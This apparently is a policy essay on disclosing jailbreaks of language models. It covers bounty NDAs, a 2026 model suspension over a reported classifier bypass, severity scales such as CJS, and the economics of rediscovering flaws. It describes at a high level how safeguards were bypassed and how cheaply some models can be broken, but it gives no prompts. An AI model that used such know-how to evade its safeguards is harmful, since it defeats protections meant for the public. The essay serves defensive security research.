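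Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, had a firmer basis for treating the jailbreak they analysed as public, because its creator had already posted it openly and it was popular on a forum with 37,000 weekly visitors. They printed much of the text, with harmful examples removed, because their analysis depended on the wording. They reasoned that jailbreaks circulate freely among hobbyists but get little study elsewhere, so the paper was more likely to help security researchers than to make jailbreaks more common or effective.

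In this case, both the particular jailbreak and its category were public. Anthropic, whose models it targeted, could have read it on the forum. Its creator recommended this version for Claude Opus models older than Opus 5.5 and used a different approach for the newer one, so an attacker's gain from the text is limited. The paper may still bring it to readers who would never have visited the forum.

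### What a working example adds

Programmers have known about some types of software bug for decades, but researchers still usually report each new case because the vendor needs to know where it is in the code. A jailbreak has no such location. A developer that knows a type of jailbreak can also generate its own examples with automated tools, so another example may be less useful than a bug report.

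A 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with a machine-learning conference, argues that most new jailbreak papers look the same. It compares them to a competition for benchmark scores and says they no longer help researchers understand how secure language models are. That may be a fair judgement of their scientific value, but an attacker only needs a jailbreak that works, and finding one can take a long time.

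Davies (2025) of AISI reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's specialists needed about ten minutes to get past the safeguards for some kinds of harmful content but five hours for biological misuse. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The specialists needed those hours even though they knew the general types of attack. A published prompt that still worked could save an attacker most of that time, and a less skilled attacker might never have succeeded alone.

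A published jailbreak saves an attacker effort only until the developer blocks the prompt, and it saves little if anyone competent could find another in ten minutes. The saving also matters less if an open-weight model would suit the attacker just as well, since Davies reports that these models are about fifteen times easier to break. But if safeguards take hours to defeat and no easier model would do, a working jailbreak is valuable to an attacker even if it is of a well-known type, so its finder has good reason to tell the developer before anyone else.

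## The case for keeping jailbreak methods private

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first, and the public usually learns the method once the developer has a fix or the embargo ends. Supporters of secrecy would keep the report private. They argue that the developer needs the method to block it, but that publishing it mostly helps people who want to misuse the model.

### When publication helps attackers more

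The theory behind this view comes from Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders but does not discuss jailbreaks. They wrote it after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics also drew on that field. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the model to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

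Shevlane and Dafoe thought the AI field was importing conclusions from software without checking whether they held for AI. In their framework, the security effect of publishing depends on whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge anyway, whether each could use it, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The framework covers only the effect on deliberate misuse. Openness has other benefits, such as scientific progress, so finding that publication would harm security does not settle whether to publish.

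### What attackers gain from a published jailbreak

The harder a jailbreak is to find, the more its publication helps attackers, because fewer of them will already have it. Publication helps them little if they would soon have found the jailbreak themselves, or if they share their methods freely, as hobbyists do on public forums. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) remarks in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. If so, publishing a jailbreak helps attackers more and defenders less than publishing a software flaw does. However, Anthropic gives no data for the comparison, which probably doesn't hold for weakly guarded models.

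Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask what they would like their whole field to do. They reject the excuse, which researchers sometimes give, that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, since everyone in the field could say that. Withholding one jailbreak makes little difference while others circulate, but unskilled attackers would have less to copy if all researchers withheld theirs. This approach works only to the extent that the people who find jailbreaks see themselves as members of a field with shared rules, and many who post on X may not.

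Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For most scientific results, it excludes beginners, who wouldn't know what to do with the paper. Ready-made attack code extends the zone to people with very little expertise. A complete jailbreak prompt does much the same, because the user only has to paste it. A general description of the technique helps fewer people, at least until someone turns it into a working prompt.

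A working jailbreak may not be enough to cause harm. A person who gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill. Publishing the jailbreak removes one obstacle, and how much that matters depends on how many others remain.

### What defenders gain

The framework favours secrecy for jailbreaks mainly because the developer already has the jailbreak from the private report, so publication adds only what other people can contribute. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing different kinds of disclosure, including sharing some knowledge with a limited group, rather than treating publication as all or nothing.

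They also argue that a warning is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, because defenders already know about it, but valuable when it identifies one of a system's many hidden weaknesses. Everyone in the field now knows that models can be jailbroken, but a developer may not know about a particular universal jailbreak. The details are therefore useful to the developer in a way that they aren't to the general public.

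Publishing jailbreak methods could bring in more people to work on solutions, which is the best argument for it. Academic researchers need realistic attacks to test new safeguards against, and they may have ideas that developers lack. But only the developer can install a safeguard on a model it hosts. Researchers could also get the attacks through controlled access, although somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

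Whether a weakness can be fixed depends partly on whether it is fundamental to the system. The general weakness to jailbreaks seems fundamental, but developers can block particular techniques. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked it in over 99 per cent of cases, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Developers can easily roll out such a fix for a hosted model, but doing so for an open-weight model is nearly impossible.

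### Why software may be a poor guide

For software flaws, the answers to most of these questions favor publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy gives little protection. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore accept the case for publishing software flaws once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

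In some other fields, flaws are hard to fix even after they are disclosed. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure other than giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the disclosure custom of computer security, where flaws are easier to fix, but building owners would have had to replace their locks by hand. Research on dangerous viruses raises a similar problem, because scientists may be unable to develop a vaccine even when they know about the threat.

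Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case they describe, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no company can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

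This reason applies less well to jailbreaks. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in a product that a company controls, so it is more like a software bug than a faked voice. But the information it releases may be more like the virus research. If a model has already told someone how to make a pathogen, repairing the model doesn't protect the people that person might infect.

### The terms of the confidential bounties

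Anthropic and OpenAI put this view into practice in their bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons. Anthropic's began in 2024 with the initiative announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. In a later round, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants attacked unreleased classifiers, which gave Anthropic an ordinary commercial reason for confidentiality as well as a safety one. They needed experience in testing models or a record of finding jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it limited entry so that it could respond quickly. When the round ended in May 2025, participants moved to a new invitation-only programme covering Claude Opus 4, to which others could also apply.

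OpenAI (2025) started with a short contest for a single prompt that would get its model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry in a new chat, without triggering moderation. It offered $25,000 for the first success and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions, all on biology, and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

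In July 2026, OpenAI turned the contest into a continuous private programme with a larger reward of $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA. The continuous schedule meets one of the demands Barton-Cooper and Gleave made a few weeks later, but only for biology.

The table compares these bounties with the channel for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic opened in July 2026.

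| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic's cyber channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Invited researchers, who can apply for an invitation | Anyone |
| Highest reward | $50,000 | $25,000 in the May 2025 round | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | NDA covers all findings | Only with Anthropic's consent | After agreeing the timing |
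| Telling other developers | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

The two NDAs cover more than working prompts. OpenAI's April terms apply the agreement to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A completion is the model's answer, and "communications" seems to include messages in which OpenAI disputes or rejects a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule in Anthropic's bounty against revealing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

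### Secrecy after a fix

Keeping a method private can be useful even after the developer has blocked it, because the fix may be only partial and the method may still work on other companies' models or on open-weight ones.

Details of the fix can help attackers too. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model researchers built to generate fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the researchers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of a developer's classifier could likewise keep rewriting a request until it passed.

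Defenders of secrecy can also point out that publication cannot be undone. A developer that withholds a method too long can still release it, but nobody can recall a published method or the answers people obtained with it before the developer responded. When those answers concern weapons that could kill many people, even a small chance of a serious attack may outweigh what the public would learn from the full prompt.

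### Why cyber jailbreaks get different terms

Anthropic's terms for cyber jailbreaks resemble its terms for ordinary bugs. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company, and promises never to restrict such reports. In the rules of its public security bounty, as of May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but tells them to wait for its written confirmation. Both documents treat jailbreaks separately and give an email address for them.

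Those addresses give a researcher outside the bounties somewhere to send a weapons jailbreak, at least in Anthropic's case, contrary to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave write. But neither document makes clear whether its promises about publication apply to a jailbreak sent by email. An address also doesn't guarantee more than an automated reply, which is what Barton-Cooper got from SpaceXAI.

Treating cyber and weapons jailbreaks differently may be justified, because a software maker can patch a flaw found by a jailbroken model faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen. Even so, publicity raises a cyber jailbreak's severity on Anthropic's draft scale. One of the scale's four scores measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and it runs from zero for a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential to the maximum for one that is already public. Anthropic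 still lets finders publish, presumably because it expects to have dealt with the technique by the agreed date.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Critics object first that permanent secrecy hides how weak the safeguards are. If every participant has signed an NDA, outsiders can't learn how often the safeguards failed or how long the repairs took unless the developer tells them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the current agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Legal scholars they cite say that NDAs have also been spreading through ordinary bug bounties and weakening the custom of eventual publication.

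Developers could reply that they can inform governments without telling everyone. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and its customers learn nothing from a private notice. Developers could publish success rates and repair times without revealing any method, so the case for keeping methods private supports a narrower agreement than the ones now in use.

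Another objection is that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) may block warnings to other developers whose models share the weakness. Anthropic met a similar complaint about Project Glasswing, in which selected companies use its Mythos model to look for software flaws. At first, an NDA barred the companies from sharing their findings outside the programme. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic later let them tell regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

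Those findings were software flaws, but his argument applies to jailbreaks too. A second developer can use the method to protect its own model, and attackers learn nothing from a private warning unless somebody leaks it. Each new recipient adds some risk of a leak. That risk could justify rules on how to share a jailbreak, or sharing it through a clearinghouse, but it hardly justifies not telling the second developer.

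Strict terms may also drive finders away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty were largely critical on Hacker News, a technology forum. One user interested in the subject wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Others complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. A few forum comments can't show how many capable researchers stay away, or whether any of them publish or sell their jailbreaks instead. Higher rewards may keep some researchers in the programme, but money won't satisfy those who want public credit or the freedom to warn others.

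Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the independent AI evaluator last updated in August 2026, shows that researchers can publish findings while withholding dangerous details. Transluce generally tells the developer about a universal jailbreak first and the public within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer while the developer works on a fix. It may also warn other developers whose models could be affected. It can withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It may also keep some attack prompts from the developer so that it can later test a fix on examples the developer has not seen.

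Transluce says that a binding agreement may prevent it from following its own policy. For example, developers sometimes give evaluators special access to a model in return for signing an NDA.

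## The case for sorting jailbreaks by severity and by whether they can be fixed

Jailbreaks vary so much in how dangerous they are that a single rule for all of them may be a mistake. Some developers and researchers would treat the worst ones much like software flaws and be more relaxed about the rest. This requires agreement on which jailbreaks are the worst. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic could not agree about one jailbreak, and Anthropic had to withdraw its newest model for more than two weeks.

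### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone and relied heavily on classifiers to keep users from reaching the model's dangerous abilities.

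Amazon researchers found a way past those classifiers within days. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called the administration on Thursday night and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

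The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 came back the next day.

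Amazon has said very little in public. Its spokesman told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had money to lose if it exaggerated.

### Why the two sides disagreed

In the report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration. An attacker therefore didn't need to jailbreak Fable 5 to get this kind of help.

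Anthropic also argued that a user can get past a safeguard without reaching anything harmful. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent so that they are less likely to miss dangerous ones. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious group. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

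Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist, sided with Anthropic after reading the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had tried their method only on published vulnerabilities and on code they had planted flaws in. They had used several stages of prompts to produce test scripts that someone could turn into attack code. She pointed out that defenders need to do the same thing to test their patches, and she called the export controls a regulatory overreaction.

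The government's reasons come mostly from anonymous sources. One told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. An administration official said other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set.

Officials seem to have been judging the model behind the safeguards, while Anthropic was judging what the technique had extracted from it. The officials' worry was reasonable, because a technique that gets routine help today might get more dangerous help once refined. Testers could check this by trying the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic concluded from its own review that the technique exposed no such abilities. But officials did not explain their concern in the order, so Anthropic could not respond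 to any contrary evidence they might have had.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It warned that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry, since every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic later wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. On 26 June, the think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the US government set up a central place to receive jailbreak reports, assess the severity of each and match the response to it.

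An agreed scale would have given both sides the same questions to ask about Amazon's report. They would still have needed to share their evidence, and 90 minutes is not long enough to test a disputed jailbreak on eight other models.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CJS has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases a jailbreak's level on four scores.

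| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | The model gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
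| Ease of weaponization | How little effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to launch an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or almost as easy to find as if it were |

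The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the grader may raise the provisional level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is a single very dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The grader may also raise the level if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other open findings or has no near-term fix.

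The score for capability gain depends on what else an attacker could use at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that gets the same result today is CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

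On this scale, Amazon's technique would probably score at or near zero for capability gain. The draft therefore supports the position Anthropic took a few weeks earlier in its own dispute. Anthropic may still be right, since attackers gain little from a jailbreak if easier tools do the same job. But officials who saw any breach of Fable 5's safeguards as a warning about Mythos would have to rely on the grader's discretion to raise the level.

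The comparison with other tools becomes awkward if those tools include competitors' models with weak safeguards. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but that an attacker could jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If a grader counts either of those two weaker models as an existing tool, one company's poor safeguards lower the severity of another company's jailbreaks. That grade would accurately reflect the attacker's options, but if every developer graded this way, each could call its own jailbreaks minor because the others' models were just as easy to misuse.

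The four axes also leave out how many models a technique works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scoring system, counts the affected models and vendors and calls the result the "blast radius". That number matters for disclosure because each affected developer needs a warning.

The draft also leaves out what the jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is a very different risk from the same jailbreak of a model that can act on a company's live systems. CVSS has a similar gap. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used to base its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores, but replaced them with a decision framework. The scores had ignored whether attackers were using a flaw and whether the affected machine was exposed to them.

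### How publication changes the score

Suppose a researcher spends months finding a technique and reports it only to Anthropic. The technique scores zero for discoverability, so if its other three scores add up to 7, its total is 7. The researcher then posts the technique online, and its discoverability score rises to the maximum. If that maximum is 4, as it is for capability gain, the total becomes 11, although neither the model nor the technique has changed.

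Each level is several times worse than the last, so adding points roughly multiplies the danger. On this scale, publishing an already serious jailbreak therefore does more harm than publishing a mild one. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 however many people read about it. The draft gives some support to letting researchers publish minor jailbreaks freely, though it sets no rules for publication.

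The score is less helpful for deciding how quickly to fix a confidential jailbreak. If the finder plans to publish in two months, a current discoverability score of zero understates the urgency, and the developer would do better to plan for the severity level the jailbreak will reach on that date. The scoring could also encourage finders to publish early, since a finder whose report the developer has ignored can raise the jailbreak's severity by posting it.

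Anthropic's draft gives a full score to a technique that is "so easy to find that it might as well be public" and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. An easy technique that a trusted reporter finds first and keeps confidential fits both descriptions. The full score seems safer, because attackers can still find the technique on their own.

### Transluce's three conditions

A severity score measures how much damage a jailbreak could do, but whether waiting to publish would help depends on whether the developer can use the time to fix it. Transluce, an independent evaluator, considers both severity and fixability in the disclosure policy it adopted in August 2026.

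Transluce treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions. People must widely agree that the flaw is undesirable. Malicious users must be able to exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, with meaningful help from the model. And a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Most weaknesses in safeguards do not qualify, but Transluce includes a small minority that are especially severe. These are weaknesses related to priority areas such as offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and techniques, like universal jailbreaks, that are broad enough to be used in those areas.

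Transluce's rule of telling the developer first, and the public within 60 days, generally applies to these flaws. Developers can lose all advance notice if they offer researchers no safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against them.

Transluce's second category, behavioural flaws, covers most other problems, including flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, based on whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, keeping quiet for 60 days would mainly protect the developer, because attackers gain little from learning about the flaw, while customers who knew about it could switch to a safer product.

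An embargo makes little sense for a severe flaw that nobody can patch, such as one in an open-weight model, because the model will be just as vulnerable when the embargo ends. In such cases, Transluce can use its exception for dangerous details to withhold them.

### The release controls in the MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, released *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which applies similar criteria to test results. The researchers tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11 per cent to 19 per cent.

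The researchers decided what to release by considering how severe each weakness was, whether it transferred to other models, whether attackers could use it at scale and whether anyone could patch it. They treated every publication as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each type of harmful content, they also asked whether attackers mainly lacked materials or the information a jailbreak can supply.

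They published an overall grade for each model, the scoring rules and the average results for each type of attack. They withheld the prompts, the code and even the names of the particular techniques, although all of them came from existing work. A list of known techniques is less useful to someone who wants to misuse a model than knowing which ones work. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions.

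Maple and colleagues plan to publish different amounts of detail for different topics, even among the most severe. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for individual models, because child-safety experts said that organisations responding to it would find them valuable. The same kind of information can help attackers in one field and defenders in another, so a single severity score isn't enough to decide what to publish.

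For now, MLCommons is withholding individual models' results on every type of harm, partly because its automated grader makes too many errors. A member organisation had suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, but MLCommons can't yet calculate margins that account for the grader's errors. A vendor or finder who publishes a severity score based on a few successful attempts could reasonably be required to include a margin of error too.

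MLCommons also tells developers less than Transluce would. Transluce withholds only some prompts and tries to give developers representative, reproducible examples. Maple and colleagues would tell developers how their model fails in general but keep the test prompts secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass the test without making it safer. Secrecy suits a benchmark because its designers want to reuse it, but a developer trying to block one dangerous jailbreak needs the actual method.

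### Whether universal jailbreaks have a specific fix

Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but it also requires a security vulnerability to have a specific and feasible fix. Universal jailbreaks don't meet that requirement if the flaw is the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. They may meet it if the flaw is one particular technique, which the developer can often block. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, but that technique was not universal, and a universal one may exploit something more basic in the model.

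The narrower reading fits the policy better, because a finder reports one technique and not the general weakness. Even then, whether a fix is "feasible" depends partly on how much usefulness and revenue the developer is prepared to give up. Moussouris said nobody could stop Amazon's method from working without making models less effective at finding bugs. Anthropic did block it, but doing so meant refusing harmless coding requests more often. The developer of a hosted model can also always switch off the affected feature or withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do in June.

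An outside researcher such as Transluce can't establish that a fix is feasible before contacting the developer, because that takes information only the developer has. It seems more sensible to report any severe jailbreak privately first, and then use the developer's answer to decide how long to wait and how much to publish. Transluce's decision to name universal jailbreaks as vulnerabilities has much the same effect, even if the third condition is hard to apply to them.

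The lack of a fix can raise a jailbreak's level on the CJS scale, but under Transluce's policy it counts against giving the developer advance notice. The two rules are compatible, since a dangerous jailbreak is worse if nobody can block it, and waiting for a fix is pointless if none is coming. Even then, a finder can warn the developer, which may be able to monitor for the technique and close accounts that use it.

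### Who should decide the grade

Software vendors often rate the severity of flaws in their own products. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of bug bounty reports, describes how vendors use the reports to reproduce flaws and assign their severity. On the bounty platform Huntr, published reports appear with their agreed CVSS ratings, so anyone can compare the ratings with the evidence. Outsiders can't do this for a jailbreak if its method stays secret.

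A developer has reasons to grade a jailbreak low. Anthropic has promised to start deploying defences immediately against the most severe jailbreaks and to notify the government of significant ones, so a high grade creates work and attracts scrutiny. Since June, it might also lead to a suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of reports, which shows that finders already suspect such motives. The rule against lowering a provisional CJS level offers limited protection, because a grader who wants a low level can give low scores from the start. Capability gain is the easiest score to lower, since it depends on which other tools the grader chooses for comparison.

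Developers might sometimes prefer a high grade, for example to justify keeping a finder quiet for longer. But a finder may want a larger reward, and a rival company may gain if a competitor has to withdraw its model. Handing the grading to a government or a finder would therefore replace one bias with another.

Outsiders can check some grades without seeing the jailbreak. If a developer says weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities, it can publish the vulnerable code so that others can test those models on it. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, so publishing their tasks would probably have done little harm. Checking a grade this way would be much harder for biological weapons, because the test questions and answers might themselves be dangerous. An independent expert would then have to see the evidence privately.

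Resilient Cyber argues for moving the scale to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, because a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers many kinds of AI flaw. The writer is a founding member of that project, so he or she has an interest in its success. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and US government agencies, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

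The industry has instead continued with its own scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale would make it harder for each company to invent criteria that suit its own model, but it would not provide an independent grader.

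The US government might also use criteria that nobody outside it can check. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but was not releasing it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it follows a transparent process based on technical facts. If officials judge jailbreaks by a confidential standard, researchers won't know which findings could lead to a model being taken offline, and customers who lose access won't be able to tell whether the decision was justified.

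## Does an endless supply of jailbreaks make each fix worthless?

People report jailbreaks privately so that developers can fix them, but a fix may protect nobody if attackers find another jailbreak. The security researcher Eric Rescorla raised the same doubt about ordinary software in 2004. His critics replied with data on how often two people find the same flaw, and the dispute offers a way to think about jailbreaks.

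### Rescorla's argument about software

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered a researcher who finds an unknown flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor issues a patch, but attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch and attack machines that haven't been updated. If the researcher stays silent, nobody else may ever find the flaw, so there may be no attacks. Reporting therefore reduces harm only if an attacker would have found the same flaw anyway.

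Let *p* be the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, and let *A* be the cost of the attacks that follow its announcement. If an attacker finds the flaw first, there is also a period of secret attacks, costing *B*, before the vendor learns of it. Reporting reduces the expected cost if

*p* × (*A* + *B*) > *A*

If *p* is 10 per cent, for example, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones.

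To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that every flaw in a program is equally likely to be found next. If an attacker finds *m* of *N* flaws, the chance that a particular flaw is among them is *m*/*N*. An attacker who finds 20 flaws has a 20 per cent chance of finding the researcher's flaw if there are 100 in total, and a 0.002 per cent chance if there are a million. As *N* grows, the chance falls towards zero, and so does the benefit of fixing any one flaw. Nobody knows of a limit to the number of jailbreaks, so this looks like a strong argument against reporting them.

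Rescorla couldn't count undiscovered flaws, so he checked whether people found fewer flaws as programs got older, which would suggest the supply was shrinking. He saw no clear decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. When he combined 1,391 flaws from many programs, and ignored biases that exaggerated any decline, he got a half-life of about two and a half years. The data were also consistent with no depletion. He argued that even slow depletion wouldn't justify publishing flaws, because publication brings forward attacks that might otherwise have come years later.

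This argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can fix it without announcing anything or releasing a patch for attackers to study. Rescorla conceded in a footnote that private fixes might be worthwhile even if published ones weren't. A silent fix removes the *A* on the right-hand side of the inequality, so the fix has some value as long as *p*, the chance of rediscovery, is above zero. That value still has to outweigh the staff time and the harmless requests the model will now refuse.

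### How often two people find the same flaw

In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) objected that the bugs he found were often ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

A year later, Ozment tried to measure how often flaws are rediscovered in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 named the finders of 182 flaws. For 14 of these, or 7.7 per cent, Ozment confirmed that two or three people had reported the same flaw independently. The true rate was probably higher, because people rarely report a flaw that already has a patch, and Microsoft may not have credited every finder. Ozment also found signs that the supply of flaws was being depleted in OpenBSD, an operating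 system for which he had cleaner data than Rescorla's. A later study with more data also found depletion, though it started later and was slower.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, got lower figures in 2017 from a private collection of flaws that the software makers didn't know about. CyberScoop reports that other people had discovered 0.87 per cent of them after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and that RAND measured how often flaws became public. The figures would therefore miss any attacker who found a flaw and kept it secret.

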